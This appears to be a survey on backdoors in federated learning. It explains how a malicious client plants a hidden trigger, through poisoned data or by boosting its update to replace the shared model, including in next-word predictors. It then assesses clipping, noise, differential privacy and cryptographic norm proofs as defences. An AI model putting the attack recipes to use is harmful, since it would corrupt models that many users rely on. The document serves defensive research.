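# Clipping, noise and certified robustness as defences against backdoors in federated learning

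## How does a backdoor get into a model trained by federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, called clients, without the clients handing over their data. A client may be a phone or an organisation such as a bank or hospital. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind phone keyboards and photo collections, where the most useful data are also the most private. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists as deployed examples next-word prediction in Google's keyboard Gboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk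 prediction at the bank WeBank.

Federated learning keeps each client's data private, but it also lets every client influence the shared model. A malicious client can use this influence to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs that the attacker chooses. One family of defences limits how much any single client can change the model and adds random noise to the result. Under certain assumptions, these two steps also make it possible to prove mathematically that an attack of limited size cannot change a given prediction.

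### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. Out of *N* clients in total, the server picks *n* at random and sends each of them the current global model, a long vector of weights $w_t$. Client *i* starts from $w_t$ and makes several passes over its own data by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, in which many small corrections to the weights each reduce the error on a batch of examples. The difference between the weights it ends with and the weights it received is its update, $\Delta_i$. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the server's step as a weighted average of the updates:

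$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of training examples on client *i*, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate, which sets how much of the average the server applies. With $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models. A malicious client can increase its weight by exaggerating the size of its dataset, so *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight.

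Averaging the weights of neural networks does not always give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers and got a bad model when the two had started from different random weights. When both started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either one. Federated averaging relies on this result, so all clients start each round from the same weights $w_t$.

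Sun and colleagues assume that a realistic mobile deployment has ten million clients or more, of which perhaps 100 to 1,000 take part in each round. Experiments are much smaller. The image task in BackFed has 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. BackFed uses at most 100 clients per round, when training a word predictor on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users.

### What a backdoor does, and how to measure it

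Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, gave two examples that later work has often reused. In one, an image classifier labels green cars as birds but classifies other images correctly. In the other, a keyboard model completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", an advertisement that the user takes for an ordinary suggestion. Both are semantic backdoors, meaning that the trigger is a feature that occurs in the world, so the attacker does not have to alter the input when the model is in use. A pixel-pattern backdoor, by contrast, responds to a mark that someone has to add to the image. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) adds edge-case backdoors, which target inputs that are rare in ordinary training data, and triggers whose parts the attacker distributes over several clients.

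Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs. For the attack success rate, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of backdoors that several clients plant together, give the definition

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{(x,y),\; y\neq y^*}\left[\,f_w(x \oplus g) = y^*\,\right]$$

that is, the share of test inputs carrying the trigger *g* that the model $f_w$ assigns to the attacker's target class $y^*$, counting only inputs that do not belong to that class anyway. The restriction matters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not apply it to their pixel-pattern backdoor, and an attack that had failed completely still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images really were birds. For semantic backdoors the difficulty is a different one, the shortage of test material. Their success rate for green cars comes from 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three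 photographs.

An attacker wants the backdoor to have a high success rate without changing the model's accuracy on clean data. Backdoors are hard to notice because the usual check on a model, its accuracy on held-out data, gives a normal result. The attacker also wants the backdoor to last, but later rounds of honest training tend to dilute it. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (Wan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes the backdoor's lifespan as a further measure.

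### Model replacement

The simplest attack is to put mislabelled examples into one client's data and let the client train as usual. This works poorly because the server averages the malicious update with those of many honest clients, and any remaining effect soon fades. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let the attacker control only one client in a single round, poisoned data alone failed to introduce the backdoor.

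Model replacement gets round the averaging by undoing it in advance. Suppose the attacker controls client 1 and has a model $w^*$ that performs the main task well and also contains the backdoor. The honest thing to send would be the difference $w^* - w_t$. The attacker sends a multiple of it:

$$\Delta_1 = \beta\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}{\eta\, m_1}$$

Put this into the server's formula and the boost factor $\beta$ cancels both the client's small share of the average and the server learning rate. The old model $w_t$ drops out, which leaves

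$$w_{t+1} = w^* + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{i=2}^{n} m_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}$$

The new global model is the attacker's model $w^*$ plus the average of the honest clients' updates. Once training has nearly converged, those updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new model is close to $w^*$.

With 30 clients of equal weight and a server learning rate of 1, the boosting factor is 30. For example, one weight might be 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in the backdoored one. If the honest clients don't change this weight, a malicious client that doesn't boost its update contributes a thirtieth of 0.03, and the weight moves to 0.501. With boosting, the client submits a change of 0.90, a thirtieth of which is 0.03, and the weight moves to 0.53. A smaller server learning rate makes the factor larger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 10 clients per round in their image experiment and a server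 that in effect applied a tenth of the average, so their factor was 100. If several malicious clients are in the same round, they can divide the boosted update among themselves.

One malicious client in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting clean accuracy, though the backdoor then gradually weakened. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients in the image task was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. For word prediction, controlling 0.01% of the clients (about eight) was enough for an average success rate of 50%. Data poisoning would need far more clients for the same effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in its introduction and 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) in its results. Backdoors that the attacker planted very early in training, when the global model was still changing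 a great deal, disappeared quickly, while those from later rounds tended to stay.

Boosting makes the update longer. Length is usually measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$. For an update, this is the distance between the model a client received and the model it claims to have trained. Small changes to many weights add up. In a network of 1.66 million weights, changing each by 0.001 gives a norm of about 1.3.

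Boosting an update by a factor of 30 also multiplies its norm by 30. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, nine out of ten honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. Clipping limits boosting by shrinking any update whose norm exceeds a fixed maximum down to that maximum. If the maximum is 3, an attacker who wants to avoid clipping must keep the update's norm to at most 0.1 before boosting it by 30.

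### What the attacker can do

How dangerous these attacks are depends on the threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's means and aims. Published experiments use quite different threat models, which explains some of the disagreement about whether defences work.

An attacker who controls only a client's data can carry out data poisoning, in which the client trains correctly on corrupted examples. An attacker who also controls the training software can carry out update poisoning, which means submitting any vector as the client's update. Model replacement requires this second level of control. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of the many possible kinds of attacker realistic for production systems: one who corrupts data in advance without access to the model, and one who sees the model and manipulates updates during training.

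Experiments also differ in how often malicious clients take part in training. If *k* of the *N* clients are malicious and the server samples *n* at random each round, a round contains *nk/N* malicious clients on average. Sun and colleagues compared this with a fixed-frequency attack that has the same average, in which one malicious client appears every *N/(nk)* rounds. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. At a malicious share of 3.3% (over a hundred clients), the fixed schedule puts one attacker in every round, and at 0.33% it puts one in every tenth round. Under random sampling, a little over a third of rounds would have no attacker even at the higher share. The fixed schedule was slightly more effective, and Sun and colleagues used it for most of their tests, partly to give the attacker the advantage. In other papers, the attacker takes part only once,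 or every malicious client takes part in every round for a period. Dao and colleagues found all of these patterns in the literature and chose random sampling as the practical case.

The number of malicious clients has the largest effect on whether the attack succeeds. Sun and colleagues found that, without a defence, the attack weakened as the share of malicious clients fell below 1%. Across 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the success rate every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the configuration. In one of their settings, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers, which suggests that success depends mainly on how many malicious updates reach the server. The percentage of malicious clients is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the server samples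 clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues question the assumption of up to 25% malicious clients in attack papers and up to 50% in defence papers. Their objection is fair for phones, since 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. In a consortium of at most a hundred banks or hospitals, a single malicious member makes up 1% or more, though Shejwalkar and colleagues expect contracts and professionally maintained software to reduce the risk there. They found that simple defences suffice, but their experiments concern untargeted attacks, which try to reduce overall accuracy, so more evidence is needed before applying that finding to backdoors. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) considers a threat not covered by these percentages, in which poisoned examples are spread thinly over many clients,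 whose updates then look normal. In its tests, two filtering defences kept the attack's success rate near zero while unaffected clients were in the majority, but failed once they no longer were.

Honest clients may hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the images so that only the attacker had green cars. They note that the attack also works when honest clients have similar images, but that the backdoor then fades faster. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attacker tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s. This was a harder setting for the attacker, because honest clients could hold the same 7s with the correct label, and training on them counteracts the backdoor. The more writers the attacker targeted, the harder the backdoor was to establish. Because the two papers make different assumptions about what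 honest clients hold, their figures for how long a backdoor persists are not directly comparable.

### Why the server cannot simply look

The server cannot inspect the training data for mislabelled cars, because the data never leave the clients. It can inspect only the updates, and these are hard to judge because honest ones already vary widely. People photograph different things and type different sentences, and a client with few examples overfits to them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a federated system has to accept odd-looking contributions, because its purpose is to learn from unusual data. Wan and colleagues point out that distortions caused by differing data are hard to tell from those caused by an attack.

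The server often cannot see individual updates, because they can reveal private information. In a typical keyboard model, some weights change only if the user has typed a particular word, so the non-zero entries show which words the user has typed recently. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) observed that the server needs only the sum of the updates and designed a protocol that reveals nothing else. Each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel in the sum. Further steps let the server recover the sum if some phones drop out midway. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, reports that the server's computation grows with the square of the number of users.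 This limits each secure sum to some hundreds of clients, so larger rounds combine several sums.

According to *CQSA* (2026), secure aggregation hides malicious updates along with honest ones. The server sees only the total, so it can't pick out even a boosted update that is thirty times too long. Much of the research on defences sets this problem aside. Dao and colleagues, for instance, assume a trustworthy server that can see each update individually. Any defence that filters out suspicious updates one by one needs a similar assumption.

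A server that cannot tell which client is malicious can still limit what any one client is able to change, and privacy research supplies a precise form of such a limit. User-level differential privacy, as McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, define it, compares two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in whether they include all the examples of one particular user. A randomised training procedure *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

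$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Small values of ε and δ mean that one user's presence barely changes the probability of any outcome, and *S* can be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. Training a language model with 763,430 users gave ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹. Since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand without a given user could still have a probability of one in ten with that user.

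## What does clipping client updates achieve, and how is the bound chosen and enforced?

Clipping limits one client's influence directly: the server shrinks every update whose L2 norm exceeds the clipping bound *M* to that length, without changing its direction. If the *n* clients in a round have equal weight, the server's step becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\cdot\min\left(1,\;\frac{M}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2}\right)$$

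With a bound of 3, clipping leaves an update of norm 2 unchanged and shrinks an update of norm 90 to a thirtieth of its length. Sun and colleagues write the clipped step as a sum, without dividing by *n*, but their unclipped step is an average. The limits derived below assume an average in both cases.

A server could also reject updates longer than *M* instead of clipping them. Rejection would be stricter against an attacker who doesn't know *M*, since a boosted update would contribute nothing. But Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker does know *M*, and in that case both rules limit the attacker equally. Under either rule, the attacker can contribute any vector of norm at most *M*, and gains nothing by sending a longer one, because the server would either drop it or clip it to a vector of norm *M* that the attacker could have sent anyway. The choice still matters to honest clients,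 because rejection discards a long honest update entirely, whereas clipping keeps its direction.

### The limit on one client's influence

With a server learning rate of 1, each clipped update has weight 1/*n* in the average, so one client can move the global model by at most *M/n* in a round, whereas model replacement depends on having no such limit. For *M* = 3 and *n* = 30, the limit is 0.1.

Clipping slows an attack but does not prevent it, because the limit applies to each round separately. If one malicious client per round pushes the model in the same direction for *T* rounds, the pushes add up to *TM/n*. If the backdoored model is at a distance of 3 from the current one, a boosted update covers that distance in one round without clipping. With clipping at *M* = 3 and *n* = 30, the attacker needs 30 rounds, or more if honest clients' updates move the model back.

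How much it slows the attack depends on the share of malicious clients. Random sampling puts *nk/N* of them in a round on average, and each moves the model by at most *M/n*, so together they move it by an average of at most

$$\frac{nk}{N}\cdot\frac{M}{n} = \frac{kM}{N}$$

per round. The number of clients per round cancels out. Larger rounds dilute each malicious client but also admit more of them.

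These limits assume that the server weights all clients equally and uses a learning rate of 1. If the server weights clients by dataset size instead, a client with a share *s* of the total weight can move the model by *sM*, so a client that exaggerates its dataset size recovers some of the influence that clipping removed. A server learning rate of *η* multiplies every limit by *η*. The limits also restrict only how far the weights move, and a short step in a well-chosen direction may change the model's behaviour more than a long step in a random one. Finally, honest clients in later rounds train from the shifted model, which changes their updates, and *TM/n* does not include this indirect effect.

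### The first test of clipping

Sun and colleagues tested clipping in 2019 on handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. Each client was one writer with about 100 images, and the 30 clients in a round each trained a small convolutional network with five passes over their own digits. In most runs the attacker targeted the 7s of 30 writers, about 300 images.

Clipping would have scaled down any boosted update with a norm above *M*, so the attacker used what Sun and colleagues call a norm-bounded attack. The malicious client trains towards the backdoor but repeatedly pulls its weights back to within a distance *M/β* of the global model, where *β* is the boost factor. After boosting, the update has a norm of at most *M*, so clipping doesn't change it. Sun and colleagues tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10, which leave the attacker distances of 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 before boosting. Averaging over 30 clients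 cancels the boost, so the malicious update moves the global model only as far as the attacker trained. This is why the distance of 0.1 for a bound of 3 equals the limit *M/n* calculated above.

With one malicious client in every round, a bound of 3 stopped most of the attack and had almost no effect on clean accuracy, since few honest updates exceeded it. A bound of 5 did not stop the attack by itself, and Sun and colleagues then combined it with noise. They used the loosest bound, 10, to compare malicious shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, and the attack was much weaker at the lower share. This is consistent with the limit *kM/N*, which allows an average movement of 0.33 per round at the higher share and 0.033 at the lower.

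The experiment established clipping as a baseline for later work, but it used only one small digit recogniser and one kind of attack. Sun and colleagues suspected that an attacker could do better by directly searching for the most damaging update within the bound, or by planning over several rounds. Later attackers found ways to succeed within the bound.

### Results on other tasks and against persistent attackers

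*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) repeated the digit experiment with 2,400 clients. In each round 24 clients took part, one of them malicious. The backdoor's trigger was a single white pixel in the corner of the image. The backdoor succeeded on 88% of the triggered images without a defence, 37% with a clipping bound of 5, and 7% with a bound of 3. Clean accuracy stayed around 90%.

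Elsewhere the reduction was smaller. For a semantic backdoor in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a bound of 10 reduced the success rate from 90% to 26%. In a word predictor trained on Reddit comments, the same bound reduced the success rates of three planted sentence endings from around 80% to between 60% and 70%. In a classifier of tweets, a bound of 15 reduced the success rate from 95% to 43%. Clipping did not noticeably lower clean accuracy in any of these cases. It is unclear from these figures whether language models are harder to defend or the bounds used for them were too loose.

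Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, distinguish an attacker who takes part once from one who takes part in every round. They trained on the same digits with 30 clients per round and on CIFAR-10 with 40. Their attackers knew the bound and tried three strategies: the norm-bounded attack, a version that changes only weights that honest clients rarely change, and one that simulates coming rounds to plan for them. Against one malicious client in a single round, bounds of 4 for the digits and 5 for CIFAR-10 defeated all three.

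A malicious client that took part in every round was harder to stop. Without a bound, it kept the backdoor's success rate above 95% for digits and above 80% for photographs. Stopping it now required a bound of 1 for the digit model, which makes sense because malicious updates add up over rounds, while 5 was still enough for photographs. Both tests used ordinary inputs, such as 7s and green cars, but a persistent client can plant backdoors on rare inputs despite the bound.

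Clipping also becomes less effective as the share of malicious clients in a round grows. In the digit task, the attack almost never succeeded when up to 6.6% of a round's clients were malicious, but it succeeded more than 50% of the time when 26.7% were. In the photograph task, its success rate reached 50% only when half the clients were malicious. Naseri and colleagues found a similar decline with 100 clients that all took part in every round. When 50 of them were malicious, a bound of 5 reduced the digit backdoor's success rate from 98% to 47% and lowered clean accuracy by five points.

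At these high shares, Lycklama and colleagues found that attackers who only trained on mislabelled data achieved at least 60% of the success of those who also manipulated their updates. So clipping removes most of what the attacker gains from controlling the training software. The attacker still has roughly the influence of someone who follows the protocol with bad data, which a limit on update length cannot remove.

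Lycklama and colleagues consider the remaining risk acceptable in large deployments. An attacker with a few phones will probably be selected at some point, so one-off attacks are realistic, but being selected round after round would require hundreds of thousands of compromised devices. This argument is persuasive for phone keyboards, but it does not apply to a consortium of twenty hospitals, where every member takes part in every round and a compromised one can therefore attack repeatedly.

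### Choosing the bound

A bound that is too loose leaves attackers room to boost their updates, and one that is too tight shrinks honest updates so much that training slows down. In the tests by Lycklama and colleagues, bounds of 0.1 for digits and 1 for photographs slowed convergence unnecessarily, while at 10 and 30 the attacks began to succeed. Useful bounds are close to the norm of honest updates, which varies widely. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports update norms from 0.22 to 135 across six federated tasks. The norm depends on the model, the learning rate and the amount of data on each device, so a bound that worked for one system is a poor guide to the right bound for another.

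Honest updates also tend to become shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds is too loose later, when a planted backdoor is most likely to last. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recalculate the bound every round as 1.5 times the median of the norms that clients report. They use the median because a single client could raise the average by reporting an enormous norm. The resulting bounds, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for photographs, stopped attacks on ordinary inputs without slowing the main task.

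Attackers can still shift a median, but only by a limited amount. If a fraction *a* of the clients in a round are malicious and all of them report huge norms, the overall median becomes the 0.5/(1 − *a*) quantile of the honest norms. With 10% malicious clients, this is the 56th percentile of honest norms instead of the 50th, which is usually a small difference. Attackers control the median only when they make up at least half the round.

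Andrew and colleagues avoid collecting the norms altogether. Each client sends one bit along with its update, 1 if the norm was within the current bound and 0 if it was above. The server compares the fraction of ones, $\bar b$, with a target *γ* and adjusts the bound for the next round:

$$M \leftarrow M\cdot\exp\left(-0.2\,(\bar b-\gamma)\right)$$

The server lowers the bound if too many updates fit within it and raises it if too few do, until a fraction *γ* of the update norms lie below it. With *γ* = 0.5, the bound follows the median. The server changes the bound by a percentage, so the bound can start very low. If it clips every update, it grows tenfold in about 25 rounds. Andrew and colleagues started from 0.1 on every task. They also add noise to the count of updates that fit within the bound, so that the count reveals little about any one client. With 100 clients per round, this requires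 only 0.5% more noise on the updates for the same privacy guarantee.

Andrew and colleagues compared median clipping with the best fixed bound for each task, chosen in hindsight, with noise added in both cases. The results were practically the same on five of the six tasks. For example, both methods reached 55.1% accuracy on classifying photographs into 100 classes and 24.4% on next-word prediction. The exception was predicting tags for questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, where the best fixed bound scored 56.1 and the median 51.5. That task did best with a very low bound. They designed median clipping for privacy and did not test it against attackers.

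Under the update rule, one client that lies about its bit in a round of 100 changes $\bar b$ by 0.01 and the bound by 0.2%. If a share *a* of clients always report 0, the bound settles where a fraction *γ*/(1 − *a*) of honest norms lie below it. For *γ* = 0.5, the result is the same as for the median of reported norms. For *γ* = 0.9, once more than 10% of clients always report 0, the fraction of ones can never reach the target and the bound rises without limit. A high target therefore clips fewer honest updates but is easier to manipulate. A server that sees only the sum of the bits also needs some assurance that each one is 0 or 1, since a client that submitted −1,000 could move the bound as it liked.

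Lycklama and colleagues reject the plain median as a bound because it would discard half the updates and drastically slow training, whereas Andrew and colleagues recommend it as the default. The disagreement comes partly from the difference between discarding an update and shortening it, and partly because Andrew and colleagues tried larger server learning rates to make up for the shorter updates. Raising the learning rate doesn't harm privacy, but it offsets the security gained from a smaller bound. The limit on a client's influence is *ηM/n*, which stays the same if the server halves the bound *M* and doubles the learning rate *η*.

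Clipping at a constant percentile can also introduce a bias that never fully disappears. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of this with stochastic gradient descent, and shows that changing the percentile over time can control the bias. The analysis covers random noise with occasional extreme values, but not deliberate attacks.

The server can also clip each layer of the network separately. If layer *l* has its own bound $M_l$, the norm of the whole update is at most $\sqrt{\sum_l M_l^2}$. With four layers and an overall limit of 3, equal layer bounds would be 1.5 each. These bounds stop an attacker from concentrating an update of norm 3 in one layer, but they also restrict honest clients whose data mainly affect one layer. *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) adapts the bounds by layer and by round, on the grounds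 that a single fixed threshold clips too much in some places and causes too much noise in others. On a regression task, the method reached the same target score with a privacy loss of about ε = 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a static threshold. The paper measures only accuracy, privacy and speed, so the method's effect on backdoors is unknown.

### What clipping costs clients with unusual data

A bound shared by all clients shrinks long updates the most. These may come from clients with a lot of data, who take more training steps, or from clients whose data differ from what the model already handles well. If the bound is 1, a client with an update of norm 4 keeps a quarter of its influence, while a typical client keeps all of it. Average accuracy can hide this effect. In tests by Andrew and colleagues, clipping without noise improved the results on three of the tasks, but an average over all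 clients does not show how the unusual ones fared. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no choice of the norm bound *M* can both keep out backdoors on rare inputs and let the model learn from honest clients with rare data.

One response is to give clients different bounds. *PAC-DP* (2026) does this for privacy by matching each client's clipping threshold to its privacy budget. Such bounds are a weak defence against backdoors if they depend on what clients declare about themselves, because an attacker can declare whatever gets it the highest bound.

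Using different bounds for different sources of updates works better when there is good reason to trust one source more than another. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) studied networks without a server, in which every participant combines its own training with its neighbours' updates. With 60 participants, 10% of them malicious, a single bound for all updates gave poor results. At 0.05 the model did not learn, at 0.25 the attack success rate fell from 100% to 40% but the model lost much of its accuracy, and at 0.5 and 1 the attack success rate rose again. With a bound of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the participant's own, the attack success rate was zero and clean accuracy was 96% after 200 rounds. The method does not transfer directly to ordinary federated learning, because a central server has no data of its own to favour.

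### Enforcing a bound on updates the server cannot see

With secure aggregation, the server can't clip individual updates. It can ask clients to clip their own, but a malicious client will ignore the request. The usual solution is to require a zero-knowledge proof from each client, a cryptographic message that lets the server verify that the update's norm is below *M* without learning anything else about the update.

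Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, adds such proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. Each client sends a commitment to every entry of its update, along with its proof, and the server discards the update if the proof fails. A commitment hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it afterwards. The commitments can be added together without being opened, so the server can combine them across clients and open only the total. The server also checks that all the clients' random masks cancel, because a client that used inconsistent masks could otherwise distort the total without breaking the bound.

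Cryptographic arithmetic wraps around to 0 at a fixed number, so a vector that is too long can appear to satisfy a bound on the L2 norm. For example, a bound of 3 requires the sum of the squared entries to stay below 9. The vector (10, 1) has a squared norm of 100 + 1 = 101, but if the arithmetic wraps around at 101, this becomes 0 and the vector passes despite being more than three times too long. To prevent this, RoFL has the client first prove that every entry is below the bound, which keeps the sum of squares from wrapping around. The client then commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares are correct and that their sum is small enough.

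For an update with 262,000 entries, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a server-class machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each client. Each client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the plain update. These times and the upload size grow in proportion to the number of weights. At these rates, each client training the 10-million-weight Reddit word predictor of Naseri and colleagues would spend about 100 minutes creating the proof on the faster machine and upload 2.9 GB in every round.

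RoFL reduces the cost by training in a smaller random subspace, so that clients send far fewer numbers. The L2 norm is the same in the subspace as in the full model, which means that the bound still applies. Lycklama and colleagues ran complete training with 48 clients and recorded the time per round and the final accuracy:

| Task and number of weights | Secure aggregation only | With L2 proofs | With L2 proofs and compression |
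|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 19,000 | 2 s, 99% | 131 s, 99% | 26 s, 97% |
| Photographs, small network, 62,000 | 2 s, 61% | 280 s, 60% | 53 s, 58% |
| Photographs, larger network, 273,000 | 21 s, 86% | 2,250 s (extrapolated), 85% | 208 s, 82% |

Compression makes the proofs practical, but it can lower accuracy by up to four points compared with secure aggregation alone, a larger drop than clipping itself usually causes.

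Limiting the update's largest single entry, its L∞ norm, instead of its L2 norm takes less computation. The server can then check a random sample of entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. For 262,000 entries, this reduced the client's work from 154 to 9 seconds. A text model with 818,000 weights trained with 1.3 times the computation of plain secure aggregation. The sampling relies on the assumption that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. It cannot be used for the L2 norm, where a single oversized entry can make the sum wrap around. Limiting single entries also restricts an update's total influence much less than limiting the L2 norm does. If each of 262,000 entries can be as large as 0.01, the L2 norm can reach 5.1.

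*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) keeps the single server and reports under 80 seconds of computation per client for vectors of length 250,000. This is about half of RoFL's time for an L2 proof on a vector of similar length, though the comparison is rough because the machines may differ. In a talk on ACORN, Li attributes its efficiency to a different way of masking the updates, based on Ring Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations.

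Adding a second server greatly reduces the overhead of the proofs. In *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023), each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the real one, and sends one to each server. Neither part reveals anything by itself. The servers also have to rule out wraparound, which they do by testing sums of the entries with random coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 instead of examining every entry. Such a sum is small if the true norm is small, but likely to be large if the squares have wrapped around, so a few tests expose an oversized update with near certainty.

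PINE checks the bound exactly, and its proof adds 0.49%, or roughly 40 kB, to the about 8 MB that a client already sends for an update with a million entries. Earlier exact methods added more than 1,500%. An earlier method with low overhead was only approximate and might accept vectors 50 times longer than the bound, which would have let through an update boosted by a factor of 30.

This efficiency requires trusting the two servers, because PINE protects clients' privacy only as long as they do not share what they receive. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single server because companies had told them that using two was hard to set up in practice, even with an outside non-profit running the second.

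Proofs also give malicious clients a new way to disrupt the protocol. When the masks in RoFL fail to cancel, the server abandons the round and starts again with other clients. *Armadillo*, a more recent protocol with one server, guarantees that the server obtains the sum of the valid updates whatever the malicious clients do, and can check both L2 and L∞ bounds. A variant of ACORN offers similar protection, but its number of message exchanges grows with the logarithm of the number of clients, while Armadillo's stays constant. This matters when the clients are phones that may lose their connection.

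## What does added noise contribute beyond clipping?

Clipping limits how far one client can move the global model in a round, but the client still chooses the direction. The usual next step is for the server to add random noise to the averaged update. Enough noise gives every client user-level differential privacy, which also limits how much a malicious client can change the distribution of trained models. Less noise gives no useful privacy guarantee but may still stop a backdoor from working.

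### DP-FedAvg

Clipping alone cannot satisfy differential privacy. Without randomness, two datasets that differ in one client lead to slightly different models, and someone who sees the model could in principle tell which dataset produced it. Adding noise makes this harder to tell, because either dataset could then have produced the same model.

In their work on private language models, McMahan and colleagues introduced DP-FedAvg, which adds this noise to federated averaging. The server selects each client independently, with a probability that brings in *n* clients on average. It sums their clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *zM* to every entry of the sum, and divides by *n*:

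$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i}\Delta_i\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{M}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\,z^2M^2 I)\right)$$

One client can change the sum by at most *M*, so the noise multiplier *z* compares the noise with the largest contribution a client can make. After the division, the noise level on each weight of the model is

$$\sigma = \frac{zM}{n}$$

The server divides the sum of the updates by the expected number of clients, even if more or fewer take part. If it divided by the actual number, one extra client would change both the sum and the divisor. For a variant of this kind, McMahan and colleagues prove a limit on one client's effect on the average that is twice as large as the limit with a fixed divisor. In their algorithm the clients clip their own updates, which a malicious client would not do.

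The privacy loss ε depends on *z*, the number of rounds and how often the server selects a given user. With a million users and 1,000 selected per round, McMahan and colleagues calculate that *z* = 1 gives ε = 1.4 after 10,000 rounds and 8.1 after a million. Tripling the noise to *z* = 3 reduces these values to 0.49 and 1.95. With 10,000 users per round and *z* = 1, ε is 8.5 after 10,000 rounds, because each user takes part ten times as often.

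Larger rounds reduce the accuracy lost to noise, because the σ required for a given *z* and clipping bound is inversely proportional to *n*, the number of users per round. With a bound of 20 and 100 users per round, *z* = 1 requires σ = 0.2, which ruined the word predictor. Accuracy began to suffer slightly only above σ = 0.012. With a bound of 15 and 5,000 users per round, *z* = 1 requires only σ = 0.003. At that level the model predicted an estimated 17.49% of words correctly, compared with 17.62% without clipping or noise. McMahan and colleagues made this estimate by training with the same σ but only 100 users per round, after checking at another noise level that round size made almost no difference. Training with 5,000 users per round would need about 60 times the computation of ordinary training.

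### Weak differential privacy

Sun and colleagues follow the same steps as DP-FedAvg but do not aim for privacy. They clip the updates and then add only enough noise to limit the attack in experiments, an approach they call weak differential privacy. The noise multiplier therefore differs from that in DP-FedAvg, and so does ε.

*Beyond Trade-offs* (2025) combines privacy, robustness and compression in one method. In its experiments, a noise multiplier of 1 corresponds to ε = 4.5, but the multipliers of 0.1 and 0.2 chosen for CIFAR-10 correspond to ε above 300, a bound too loose to rule anything out in practice.

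Naseri and colleagues confirmed that such small noise does little for privacy. They tested an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training data. With four clients and a 100-class image classifier, a passive attacker among the clients guessed correctly 73% of the time without a defence and 70% with weak differential privacy. When the server added enough noise for ε = 5.8, the attacker was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

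### How large is the noise compared with an attack?

Two short calculations, which do not come from any of these papers, help to show what the noise can do. One concerns its total length. If each of *d* weights receives independent noise of level σ, the squares of the noise add up to about *dσ²*, so its L2 norm is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

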